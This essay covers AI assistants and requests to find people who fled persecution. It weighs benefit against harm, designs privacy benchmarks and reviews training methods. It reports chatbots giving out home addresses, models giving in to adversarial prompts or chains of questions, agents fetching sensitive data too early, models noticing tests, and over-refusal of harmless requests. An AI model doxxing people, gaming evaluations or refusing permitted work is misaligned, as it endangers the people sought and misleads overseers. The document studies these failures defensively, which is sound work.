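An assistant could get the same message from 1,000 people, giving a man's name and home town and asking where he lives now. Some of them could be relatives or old classmates, and a few could work for the government he fled. Since the messages are identical, the assistant can't help the relatives and refuse the people working for the government, so it has to choose one reply for everyone. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and asking which response would be best overall.

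A simple comparison makes the choice explicit. The assistant should give a reply only if

share of benign requesters × help given × benefit > share of hostile requesters × uplift × harm

"Help given" is how far the reply moves a benign requester towards what they need, from 0 to 1. "Uplift", also from 0 to 1, is how far the reply moves a hostile requester towards their goal, beyond what they could already do. "Benefit" is the good that results if the benign requester succeeds, and "harm" is the damage that results if the hostile requester succeeds. Benefit and harm are measured on the same scale.

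All the numbers in the next table are invented. One requester in 100 is hostile, and a pursuer who finds the man does 1,000 units of harm. The benefit averages 5 units across everyone with an innocent reason to ask, from a separated brother to the organiser of a school reunion.

| Reply | Help given | Uplift | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the address | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
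| Name only the city | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Offer to route a message through a tracing service | 0.4 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Refuse and offer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the address does more harm than good, while offering a message does ten times as much good as harm. Naming the city does as much harm as good, so a less precise answer is not automatically a sensible compromise. The city may be too vague to help a family but still enough for an informant who knows the community there.

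The conclusion that the assistant should withhold the address is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. It would reverse if the hostile share were below 0.83% (about one requester in 121), the harm below 825, the uplift below 0.25, or the benefit above 6.1. Nobody could measure these inputs precisely enough to be sure, for example, that the hostile share is 1% and not 0.8%. The conclusion in favor of offering a message is far less sensitive, because the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm until the hostile share reaches about 9%.

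A reply that passes the test may still be worse than another. If only 0.5% of requesters are hostile, giving the address passes, with a benefit of 2.5 and a harm of 1.5. Offering a message has a benefit of 2.0 and a harm of 0.1, so its net benefit is larger, at 1.9 compared with 1.0. Giving the address is better only when fewer than about one requester in 560 is hostile.

The invented figure for how often a tracing service helps may be too high. The Red Cross and Red Crescent network located about one person for every six new cases in 2025. If the service helps in one case out of six, the expected benefit of the offer falls from 2.0 to about 0.8, which is still four times the expected harm.

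The real values are hard to estimate. AI companies don't publish overall rates of misuse, and even those would not show what share of the people who send this particular message are hostile. Hostile users can also make up a larger share of messages than of people, since an officer with a list of 500 names sends 500 messages while a family usually sends one. Both shares depend on the rule itself, because an assistant that readily gives out addresses will attract people who want to misuse them.

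Uplift depends on the tools and staff the requester already has. The harm estimate depends on how likely it is that the man fled, how likely an answer is to lead to an attack or an arrest, and how bad that would be. Benefits are just as hard to estimate, because people who are refused rarely tell the company how the refusal hurt them. Both sides of the comparison should also include the harm from wrong answers.

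Some people will reject the arithmetic altogether. With these numbers, 200 successful innocent searches count for as much as one person's capture, yet the man in hiding gets none of the benefits and never agreed to the risk. A company that shares this concern could give harm more weight, or limit how much help it gives anyone in locating a living person, whatever the benefit to others. Either choice favours replies such as the offer of a message, which gives a pursuer almost no help.

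### Which signals should count

A detail in a request can matter because hostile requesters include it more often than others do, or because it raises the harm that an answer could cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of requesters are hostile, and that 30% of them ask the assistant to keep the search secret from the person they are looking for, compared with 4% of everyone else. Of 10,000 requesters, 30 hostile and 396 benign ones will ask for secrecy. About 7% of those who ask for secrecy are therefore hostile. At that rate, the assistant shouldn't give an address but could still offer to pass on a message.

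| Signal | Why it should make the assistant more careful |
|---|---|
| The request names a private person | The answer exposes one individual, who probably has no guards or staff |
| It asks where the person is now | A pursuer needs current information, while reporters and lawyers mostly ask about past events |
| It selects people by religion, ethnicity or politics | Governments persecute people on the same grounds |
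| It contains or asks for a list | Each name adds to the harm, and few families are looking for forty people |
| It follows an official template, or has fields for relatives, attitude or risk | Several users in the misuse reports revealed their employers in this way |
| The sought person must not find out | Somebody who wants to restore contact will have to make themselves known eventually |

Each signal has innocent explanations. A historian may need a list of party members from 1956, and a lawyer building a case against a torturer has good reason not to alert him. Two or three signals in one request are therefore much stronger evidence than one. A request with none of them may still be unsafe, because a careful officer can leave them all out.

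The requester's nationality or language should not count against them on its own. Someone who writes in Uyghur about a man in Istanbul may well be his cousin. If an assistant treated the language as suspicious, it would mostly turn away members of the persecuted community, while an officer looking for him could write in English.

A job title that the assistant can't verify should carry almost no weight either, since anyone can type one. If assistants gave reporters better answers, impostors would soon claim to be reporters. A user's description of their work can still help if it makes clear what kind of information they need. A reporter who needs to know where a shooting took place should get an answer because the question is about an event, and anyone else who asks should get the same answer.

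### Six requests

A woman last heard from her brother in Tripoli in 2023. She uploads a photo he posted later from a street she doesn't recognise, and asks where he is. An officer looking for him could send the same photo and story, so the assistant should not work out the location. It could reply: "I don't work out where private individuals live. The Red Cross or Red Crescent in your country can search for your brother and ask him whether he wants contact. I can help you prepare for the interview or write him a message." If the brother is a child, injured or in detention, the assistant should say so plainly and direct her to the service that can act fastest. This reply is less useful to a friend, because the Red Cross or Red Crescent would turn a friend away. The assistant can still help a friend write a message for mutual acquaintances to pass on, which the man can ignore.

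Suppose a user who claims to be a reporter wants to verify a three-year-old video of soldiers shooting civilians on a hillside. Whether the user is really a reporter doesn't matter here, because the victims are dead and the location may show that a government's denial is false. The assistant should name the most likely place as precisely as the evidence allows, explain which features support it, state its confidence, and recommend checking against satellite images. It should leave out which window the witness filmed from and where the survivors live now, because neither is needed to prove where the killings happened. If the video was instead filmed this morning and survivors are hiding nearby, a precise answer could bring the soldiers back, so the assistant should name no more than the district.

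A user who claims to be an embassy officer pastes in 400 names with old addresses and asks for current ones. The assistant should refuse to update any of the addresses, because the request combines a list, current whereabouts and an official purpose. Consulates do have honest reasons to contact their citizens, such as an evacuation or a change in passport rules, but people who want to hear from their embassy can register with it. The assistant could offer to write a public notice inviting them to do so. It should also refuse to tidy the list if the columns record relatives at home or attendance at protests. Under OpenAI's 2025 exception for material that users supply, a model might have treated the tidying as ordinary formatting.

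When a user uploads a photo of a march and asks for the marchers' names, the assistant should not name anyone. Marchers can identify themselves to an organiser who wants to thank them. The assistant can translate the placards, estimate the size of the crowd or explain what the march was about. It should avoid descriptions that could identify someone, such as "the man in the jacket of a bakery in Malmö". The reply can be short: "I don't identify people in photos of crowds, but I can help with the banners or the background to the protest."

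Suppose an exile pastes in two years of her own posts and asks what a stranger could learn from them. She needs to know that a bus in one picture has an unusual colour scheme and that three posts together reveal her employer. Because an officer could pose as her, the assistant should use only the posts she supplied, without searching for more, and point out the clues without naming the place or employer they lead to. She already knows both, so this loses her nothing, but an officer would still have to work them out. If the product lets users connect a social media account, she could show that she controls the account without giving her legal name. Control of the account is good but imperfect evidence that she is its owner, because police sometimes seize phones and force people to hand over their passwords.

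Suppose a developer asks for help with software that monitors social media. The assistant can build a tool that alerts a newsroom when many people suddenly post about an explosion, since the tool tracks events and can discard the names. The assistant should decline to add features that follow listed individuals, link their accounts across platforms, estimate where they live or record their relatives. Because finished software keeps working without the assistant, it should ask what the software is for before writing any of it, and should judge each new component by what the whole system will do. It could reply, "I can help you detect and verify events, but I won't build functions that track or identify particular people."

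### How to refuse without revealing anything

A refusal can itself expose someone. Suppose 5% of the people asked about have fled persecution, and an assistant always refuses when its search suggests that someone has fled, but only 10% of the time otherwise. Out of 1,000 requests, it will refuse 50 about people who have fled and 95 about people who haven't. An officer who gets a refusal can then infer about a 34% chance that the person has fled, up from 5%. If the assistant refused equally often for both groups, the officer couldn't learn anything from a refusal about whether the person had fled.

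The assistant should base its decision on the request, not on what it discovers about the person sought. The requester already knows what they asked, so a refusal based on the request reveals nothing new. If the request is for a private person's current whereabouts, the assistant should refuse before searching. Wen and Li found that a model that searches first may leak what it finds even if it withholds the name.

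The wording of a refusal should also be the same for everyone. "I don't look up where private individuals live" is true and reveals nothing. "I can't share that, for her safety" suggests that she is in danger, and "I can't give the location of a refugee" confirms her status. The assistant shouldn't claim to have found nothing if it has found something, because that would be a lie and would teach requesters to treat any other refusal as confirmation that it found something.

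Questions that assume a fact need the same care. If somebody asks whether a woman is still in Sweden, answering "not any more" helps a pursuer almost as much as giving a new address. The assistant should neither confirm nor correct the assumption, even when the requester says the woman fled. It should also treat exiled public figures like any others. It can name an exiled broadcaster's employer if that is public knowledge, but it should withhold her home address, as it would any other broadcaster's.

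Uniform refusals also turn away people with harmless reasons. An old classmate who wants to send a birthday card gets the same reply as an officer pursuing the person. That is tolerable when the assistant can offer to help write to a mutual friend, but less so when the user has no other way to make contact.

### Simpler rules and verified access

A company could avoid most of this weighing by having its assistant always refuse to locate private people. Such a rule is easy to test, hard to argue with, and doesn't reveal who has fled. When a user asks where a named person is now, the rule leads to nearly the same replies as weighing benefit against harm. The two approaches differ on photos and past events. If the rule covers every picture with a person in it, an asylum-seeker can't use an assistant to prove where soldiers beat him, and an exile can't check her own posts. A company that prefers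 a strict rule could limit it to people's present whereabouts and identities, and let the assistant answer questions about where something happened.

At the other extreme, an assistant could share anything that is already public. Supporters can point out that well-funded agencies have other tools, that refusals may give exiles a false sense of security, and that open records help expose powerful people as well as weak ones. These are good reasons to answer questions about an official's public conduct or a company's owners. But they don't rebut the argument from aggregation, because the soprano's Sunday routine wasn't public in any useful sense until someone assembled it. Poorer governments and lone contractors also lack the tools that well-funded agencies have.

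Verified access would let companies give fuller answers to people who have proved their identity. Anthropic's policy mentions such programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none for investigators or tracing services. In the invented example, if checks reduced the hostile share from one in 100 to one in 2,000, the expected harm of giving an address would fall from 3.0 to 0.15, while the benefit would stay at about 2.5. That would justify a good deal of help for a war-crimes team with thousands of videos to sort.

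The people who most need such access may be the least able to get it safely. An exiled freelance reporter often has no employer to vouch for them, and may have good reason not to give a company their passport and a face scan. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Anthropic's identity checks collect facial geometry. It also describes a security incident that left roughly 2,500 files from the verification company Persona accessible, though their sensitivity is unclear. A government would find a leaked list of the reporters investigating it valuable.

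Organisations could reduce this danger by vouching for their own staff. The AI company would then know which newsroom or charity is responsible for an account without holding scans of the people using it. The company would still have to exclude impostors, such as the front group that copied a real Swiss organisation's identity, and decide what to do about genuine employees of state media in countries that pursue exiles.

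Even a reliable identity check gives little evidence of why someone is searching. Michael McMahon, the private investigator in the New Jersey case, would probably have passed one. Verified users should therefore have to give a reason for each search, agree to have their searches logged for an auditor, and still go through a tracing service or a lawyer to reach a living person who may be hiding. No programme for professionals would help families much, because they can rarely prove who they are or that the person they are looking for wants to be found by them.

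## Testing whether models refuse the right requests

Researchers, journalists and AI companies have tested how models respond when someone asks where a photo was taken, where a person lives or who a person is. These tests can show that a model reveals private information, but they provide much less evidence on whether it refuses requests that endanger exiles and still answers those that don't.

### Matching the answer to the picture

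Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built the most thorough test so far, VLM-GeoPrivacy, in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* They started with more than 100,000 photos from Flickr and Shutterstock and used software to pick out those with people, private spaces or sensitive events. They then chose 1,200 of those by hand, favouring difficult ones, such as a photo with a small street sign in the background. In about three-fifths of these, the main privacy concern is a bystander.

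Human annotators decided whether a model should place each photo no closer than a continent or similar region, no closer than a country or city, or at the exact site. They first answered six questions, including how recognisable the place is, whether the photographer meant to show it, whether a face is visible and whether the photographer probably overlooked a clue. Under their guidelines, the default was to withhold the location for photos of homes, children, unlawful behaviour, religious gatherings, minority-group events and politically sensitive events.

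Two annotators independently labelled 200 of the photos. Their agreement on the right level was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They therefore applied the guidelines consistently, but this doesn't show that the guidelines suit people in hiding.

The researchers then asked models where each photo was taken and told them to be as precise as they thought appropriate. They also tried a series of increasingly specific questions and an adversarial prompt designed to override refusals. The table gives percentages for the nine models they tested in all three ways. The last three columns cover only the photos whose location the model should have withheld.

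| Model | Right level | Too precise | Too vague | Located anyway, simple question | Located anyway, series of questions | Located anyway, adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 50 | 39 | 11 | 72 | 99 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 12 | 39 | 20 | 38 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49 | 30 | 22 | 55 | 88 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48 | 46 | 7 | 86 | 85 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 44 | 8 | 82 | 93 | 98 |
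| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 44 | 10 | 83 | 98 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | 45 | 48 | 7 | 84 | 99 | 98 |
| o4-mini | 45 | 48 | 8 | 85 | 95 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43 | 34 | 23 | 68 | 100 | 100 |

The published error rates imply that the annotators chose the strictest level for about 40% of the photos, the middle level for 20% and the exact site for 40%. A model that always named the exact site would be right about 40% of the time, so o3's 50% is a poor result.

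Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 chose the right level about equally often but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5 located 84% of the photos it should have left alone, which can expose people, while Claude often withheld the location of harmless photos, which can frustrate users such as tourists. Comparing the two on accuracy alone would miss this difference.

o3 mostly withstood the adversarial prompt but gave way almost every time to a series of ordinary questions. A test that asks only once would miss this weakness.

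The models did not reliably follow the rules even when given them. When GPT-5 had the guidelines and a list of options, it picked the right level for 65% of the photos. Its free-form answers matched its multiple-choice answers only 38% of the time. When a face was visible, the annotators became much more cautious, but the models became only slightly more cautious.

Small differences between models mean little because results vary between runs. In the main experiment, o3 was too precise for 39% of the photos, but in three further runs the average was 46%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models from the same developers may behave differently.

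### Asking for a home address

Journalists have run simpler tests. Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* gives more detail on Futurism's test of Grok, in which some requests were just a name and the word "address". For the 33 private people, Grok returned ten current home addresses, seven outdated ones and four work addresses. In about a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often several with similar names. It declined only once, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests.

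Grok also frequently added phone numbers and relatives' addresses that nobody had asked for. A government that wants to pressure an exile's family could use those even if the exile's own address was wrong.

Sherman asked four other chatbots for "someone's home address" without naming anybody, so they had no address to give. Their refusals show how they talk about privacy, but not whether they would withhold a particular person's address.

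Even a chatbot that has genuinely refused a request may answer a similar one later. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), ChatGPT gave a reporter their own old address and phone number about five months after Futurism's testers had seen it decline such requests. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes ongoing research into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. That research may show how common such answers are.

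Neither Futurism nor Sherman included requests that a chatbot ought to answer, so a chatbot that refused every question about a person would have passed. *ToolSmith* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search with text and images, reports that GPT-5 made the opposite mistake. It declined to name people in photographs or give a researcher's affiliation, even when the answer was a widely indexed fact about a public figure. *ToolSmith* scored each refusal as wrong, though a privacy test could have given credit for it, and on some tests GPT-5 ended up below much smaller models.

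### What system cards report

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's include a category for personal data. In the GPT-5 system card's tests, another model grades each conversation, and the score is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the personal-data score rose from 0.876 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 0.908 for the October version.

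OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so these figures are not estimates of how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card explains that models had come close to the maximum score on an earlier, easier test.

OpenAI's score also penalises only one kind of error, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect 1.000. Since the score covers personal data as a whole, an improvement could come entirely from requests that have nothing to do with finding people.

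Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions an updated set of long test conversations about tracking and surveillance. Across Anthropic's safety tests, Sonnet 5 did about as well as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but tended to raise concerns earlier, for instance by asking what a requested product was for before starting work. Raising concerns early matters most for surveillance software, though a requester can still lie about the purpose.

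In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on Anthropic's own website, where the company adds safety instructions. These findings cover harmful requests of every kind, so they are only indirect evidence about searches for exiles.

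### What the tests keep constant

VLM-GeoPrivacy assigns each picture one correct answer, regardless of who asks. In one example, a person with a clearly visible face is at a recognisable local site, and the model should name the exact location. A model that does so is marked correct even if the person has fled and the requester works for the government they fled. The test can also penalise useful answers. In another example, the model should decline to locate a protest at the Ukrainian parliament in Kyiv, so a model that named the location to help a reporter check whether the picture is genuine would be marked wrong.

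Yang and colleagues deliberately held the requester constant. A model usually can't know what the photographer intended, and a stranger could lie about it. This is a good reason to ignore claims that make a request look innocent, but a weaker reason to ignore signs of danger, since hardly anybody would falsely claim to be an officer compiling a watch list. A better test could treat the picture's label as an upper limit on what the model reveals, and expect it to reveal less when the conversation suggests a hostile purpose.

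No test found so far varies the requester's purpose or the danger to the person being sought while keeping everything else the same. AI companies may have such tests but not publish them. The experiments with paired tables in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* come fairly close because they changed only the request, but they did not vary who was asking or what would happen to the person found.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares questions that a model declines because it lacks the answer with questions that it declines for safety. Its closely matched prompts include 20 sets about access to personal data and 10 about surveillance and stalking, but a brother and a secret policeman who ask for the same address would both belong in the safety group.

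Some researchers define certain kinds of requests as malicious. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, includes requests for a person's address in the list of malicious requests it gives annotators. The instructions also tell annotators to consider the context, but someone who followed the list literally would mark a family's search for a relative as malicious. A model that refused to help the family would then appear to have responded correctly.

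### Pairs that differ in one respect

A test could use pairs of conversations that differ in only one detail. That detail should change the answer in some pairs but not in others.

| What differs | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The information requested | A user asks which village appears in an old video of a shooting, or asks where a survivor in the video lives now | Name the village, but don't look for the survivor |
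| Evidence of purpose | A user asks which monument a man is standing beside, after planning a holiday or after pasting in a file on the man's relatives and political views | Name the monument only for the holidaymaker |
| Danger that the user mentions | A user asks which town a choir is singing in, and may add that the soprano left her country after police questioned her | Name the town only if the user has not mentioned the danger |
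| A job title that nobody can check | The user claims to be a reporter or a student | Give both the same answer |
| Danger that only a search would reveal | The user asks where a woman lives, and a web page may or may not mention her asylum claim | Refuse both in the same words, before searching |

Without the last two rows, a model could score well by trusting job titles, or by refusing only after it discovers that someone has fled.

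The people whom models are asked to find in these tests should be fictional or have agreed to take part, as the computer scientists in the profiling experiment by Chen and colleagues did. But an exile can't consent on behalf of relatives whom an agent might find while searching. For the riskier requests, researchers could invent both the people and a closed set of web pages about them, so that an agent has something to find but can't expose anyone real.

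The same experiment shows why a test should record whether answers are correct. Without web search, DeepSeek V3 never refused to compile a file, but none of the facts it supplied were correct. A count of refusals alone would have made it look more dangerous than a model that refused half the time and answered accurately the rest of the time.

Native speakers should write the conversations in several languages, such as Uyghur, Persian, Tigrinya, Turkish and Russian, since a request translated from English may not sound like what an officer or a worried sister would write. Researchers should report results separately for each language, because a model could have a good average score but protect people only when the requester writes in English.

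Some test requests should be spread over many messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes conversations in which small, harmless-looking tasks add up to a harmful purpose. It also includes copies of such conversations that end with the assistant refusing once the purpose has become clear. These pairs vary the assistant's behaviour rather than who is asking, but the format would suit this subject too. A harmful conversation could be paired with a harmless one that starts with the same tasks, such as translating posts and sorting them by date, but leads to an article about a protest instead of a list of its organisers. Researchers could then record when the model stopped helping with the list and how much it had already supplied.

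Researchers should score agents on what they do as well as what they write. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of agents that can use outside tools, describes a model that stated a condition for looking up a client's profile, then requested the sensitive data before the condition was met. The study classifies this as compliance, though a grader who read only the text might have been satisfied. When testing a search for an exile, researchers should record every page the agent opened, every fact it saved and everything it passed to another program. Wen and Li found in *AGENTDOXX* that an agent may have retrieved a name that its answer leaves out.

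Warnings to the agent are also worth testing. In *PrivacyPeek*, an instruction to respect privacy left more than half of the risk in place, and marking information as confidential made leaks worse. A note that somebody's address must stay secret could therefore increase the risk that the agent reveals it.

Exile groups should help decide which answers are too precise. They may know that a town has only one Uyghur restaurant, or that police in their home country visit the parents of anyone seen at a particular commemoration. Reporters, asylum lawyers and tracing caseworkers should label the pairs too, since people who think only about the danger may classify too many useful answers as unsafe. If the labelers still disagree about a pair after discussing it, the researchers should report it separately instead of deciding by majority vote.

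The labellers also need protection, because an informant like Shujun Wang, who helped found a pro-democracy group in New York, could well end up on such a panel. Labellers should be able to work without learning one another's names, and should never have to describe their own escape routes or hiding places to justify a label.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Two rates summarise how well a model handles the pairs in which the answer should change:

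over-disclosure rate = hostile requests answered too precisely ÷ all hostile requests

under-disclosure rate = benign requests answered too vaguely ÷ all benign requests

Here "hostile" includes any request whose wording or context should make the model withhold the detail. Refusing a benign requester who should have received more counts as giving too vague an answer.

Suppose a test has 200 matched pairs, each with one hostile and one benign request. A model answers 20 of the hostile requests and refuses 60 of the benign ones. Its over-disclosure rate is 20 ÷ 200, or 10%, and its under-disclosure rate is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. It answers 70% of benign requests and 10% of hostile ones, and the difference, 60 percentage points, measures how well it distinguishes between the two.

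| Model | Over-disclosure | Under-disclosure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 10% | 30% | 60 points |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers half of each at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap between a model's refusal rates for hostile and legitimate requests isn't enough to choose a model. A model that refuses 90% of hostile requests and 30% of legitimate ones has a gap of 60 points. One that refuses 70% and 10% has the same gap but answers three times as many hostile requests. Researchers should therefore publish both rates.

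It also helps to count the pairs in which the model got both requests right. The example has between 120 and 140 such pairs, depending on how many of the 20 wrongly answered hostile requests are paired with one of the 60 wrongly refused benign ones.

These rates aren't directly comparable with those in VLM-GeoPrivacy, where Yang and colleagues divide the number of each type of error by the total number of photos. GPT-5 was too precise for 48% of all photos, but a model can only be too precise when the right answer is less specific than an exact site. That was true of about 60% of the photos, and GPT-5 was too precise for nearly 80% of those. By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4 was too vague for about two-thirds of the photos where the right answer was a country or something more specific.

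The size of a mistake matters as well, so the published results should separate country, city and site.

A test with equal numbers of hostile and benign requests also has a very different mix from ordinary use. If 1 in 100 real requests is hostile, 10,000 requests include 100 hostile and 9,900 benign ones. The model in the example would answer 10 of the hostile requests and refuse 2,970 of the benign ones. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm the answers could cause and the benefit lost through the refusals.

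Finally, 200 pairs is a fairly small test. With 20 errors in 200 hostile requests, the true over-disclosure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 15%. If the researchers divided the pairs equally among five languages, each would have only 40, and a measured rate of 10% in one language could mean a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 23%. They would need many more pairs to show that a model is equally safe in Uyghur and English.

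### What could distort the results

Most large tests rely on another model to grade the answers. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of the 640 grades that Yang and colleagues checked by hand. That level of agreement is enough to detect that GPT-5 is too precise for half of all photos, but the remaining errors could badly distort a low rate. Suppose a model wrongly answers 4 of 200 hostile requests, and the grader misjudges 4% of all replies. The grader will flag about 8 of the 196 safe replies by mistake, so the measured rate will be about 6% instead of 2%. People should therefore check every reply the grader flags and a sample of the rest.

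Graders can also miss a disclosure inside a refusal. Yang and colleagues' software first looked for typical refusal phrases and classed any reply that contained them as withholding the location. It could misclassify a reply that declined to name the site but described the tram line beside it.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Recognising tests has so far had a modest effect on its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models reasoning about how they will be graded, and warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. If recognising a test makes a model more cautious, the measured over-disclosure rate will be too low.

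Invented names and melodramatic villains would make a test easy to recognise. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* revised any matched prompts that contained words such as "fictional" or "hack", and a test about exiles should do the same. The model should see the two prompts in each pair in separate sessions. An AI company could also compare the results with its model's replies to similar requests from real users. That check matters because Claude, despite testing, still complied with much of the surveillance work in Anthropic's misuse reports.

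The test should also include hostile requesters who claim to be reporters and real reporters who give no job title. If every benign request begins with "I'm a journalist" and no hostile one does, a model can get a perfect score by believing whatever users say about themselves. In one transcript in *Behavior Beyond Text*, a user posing as a senior physician asked for a restricted patient record, and the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B requested it at once. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

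Publishing the whole test, including the models' replies, would show a security service which hostile requests get answered and by which models. Developers could also train on the published pairs, and a higher score would then be weak evidence of how a model handles new requests. Yang and colleagues provide links to their photos instead of copies and require anyone who uses the test to accept ethical terms. This may be enough for photos that were already public, but a hostile government would ignore the terms.

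The researchers could instead publish their method, a few harmless examples and each model's error rates, and have an independent organisation keep the remaining pairs private. Outsiders then couldn't check most of the labels, which is a serious drawback when exiles, reporters and AI companies disagree about what an assistant should reveal. The organisation could let a few people from each group inspect the hidden pairs under supervision, and replace some every year in case they leak.

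## Training models to make the distinction

A company whose model reveals too much or refuses too often can put a written rule in the prompt, train the model on example answers, reward it for good answers, or alter its internal calculations while it writes. Researchers have tested all of these methods on whether models reveal where a photo was taken or other private information. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train a model on searches for people who have fled persecution, so the evidence comes from these related problems.

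### Degrees of precision and written rules

The idea of grading how much of a location a model reveals goes back to GPTGeoChat, a set of 1,000 conversations about photos. In *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, Mendes, Chen and colleagues (2024) had people ask GPT-4v, an early OpenAI model that could read images, where photos were taken. The researchers labelled how precise a location the model had revealed at each turn, then tested whether other models could tell when it had revealed too much. General models with written instructions did as well as models trained for the task when the details were countries and cities. Training on labelled examples seemed to be necessary for finer details, such as the name of a restaurant or building, which matter most to an exile whose pursuer already knows the city.

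Written rules have had mixed results. In an October 2026 study, Chen and colleagues added a privacy policy to the prompts of four small vision-language models and tested them on photos from VLM-GeoPrivacy, the test that sets a proper level of precision for each picture. The policy hardly changed the results for Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight Chinese model, whose answers were too precise for 41.7% of the photos with the policy and 43.6% without it. Llama-3.2-11B changed a great deal, but mostly by giving less precise answers overall. The share of its answers that were too precise fell from 40.7% to 23.9%, while the share that were not precise enough rose from 20.6% to 40.7%.

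Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes research that found the same tendency with personal information, where models given privacy instructions shared everything or nothing. GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from one to 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. This instability helps someone who keeps asking. If a model has a 10% chance of revealing an address on each independent attempt, someone who asks seven times will more likely than not get it.

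Wen and Li's instruction not to identify people worked much better on average, though it had little effect on some models. A written rule is still worth having because a company can add one in an afternoon, but it can't be the only protection.

### Learning from example answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of requests and good answers. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 605 answers that followed the human labels, such as declining to locate a photo of a home and mentioning privacy, or naming the site in a photo of a landmark. Training on these answers reduced Qwen3.5-4B's over-disclosure more than any other method in the study, to 13.2%, but raised its under-disclosure from 9.1% to 22.6%. Fine-tuning can also damage unrelated skills. An older model, InstructBLIP, fell from 75.6% to 43.9% on a test of ordinary questions about pictures, although the other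 three models lost little or improved.

Training can also make models more cautious without making them more discerning. In *Reinforcing privacy reasoning in LLMs via normative simulacra from fiction* (2026), Franchi, Choksi and colleagues trained models on material from ten novels, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *1984*. They used software to extract passages in which one character tells another something, along with the social norms that the exchange followed or broke. Most of the fine-tuned models leaked less private information, but they did not get reliably better at judging whether a particular disclosure was proper, and their accuracy on VLM-GeoPrivacy fell.

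*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in models trained to admit what they don't know. It addresses the problem with preference training, in which the model is shown a better and a worse answer to the same question. For location requests, a trainer could pair an answer that names a landmark with a needless refusal, and mark the first as better. That would teach the model when caution is unnecessary, but the paper is about honesty, and nobody has shown that the method works for privacy.

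### Rewarding good answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a request, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) first had models reason explicitly about what information suits the task, then rewarded them for judging it correctly. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that about 700 synthetic examples were enough to reduce improper disclosure substantially while keeping the models useful. The models in these experiments handled information for a user, for example when sending a message, and did not have to decide whether the user was dangerous.

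After Franchi and colleagues added reinforcement learning to one of their fine-tuned models, it scored highest on a test about US health-privacy law, and its judgements matched ordinary people's privacy expectations more closely than any other model's. Its performance on photo locations barely changed, so a model can apparently learn to reason about privacy from Jane Austen's writing without learning which photos are safe to locate.

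The method depends on a reliable grader. Franchi and colleagues checked 50 cases from one privacy test and found that the grading model had misjudged at least one of the compared answers in 40% of them. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tries to correct such errors with human judgement. Its 599 annotators made 3,516 detailed annotations on 1,350 samples, and an automated grader became more reliable when given their explanations. Small open-weight models trained with this grader came closer to human privacy norms. Exile groups could contribute similar explanations of why a particular answer is too precise.

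Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a small checking module that developers can add to an agent instead of retraining the model. A company could update such a module as soon as an exile group reported a new danger.

### Safe partial answers

If a grader checks only whether the model refused, the model gets no credit for telling a family how to contact the Red Cross. OpenAI addressed this in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe training that judges the safety of the answer instead of sorting requests into allowed and forbidden ones. The model first learns to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer without the dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. During reinforcement learning, each answer then gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and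 the reward is their product:

r = h × s

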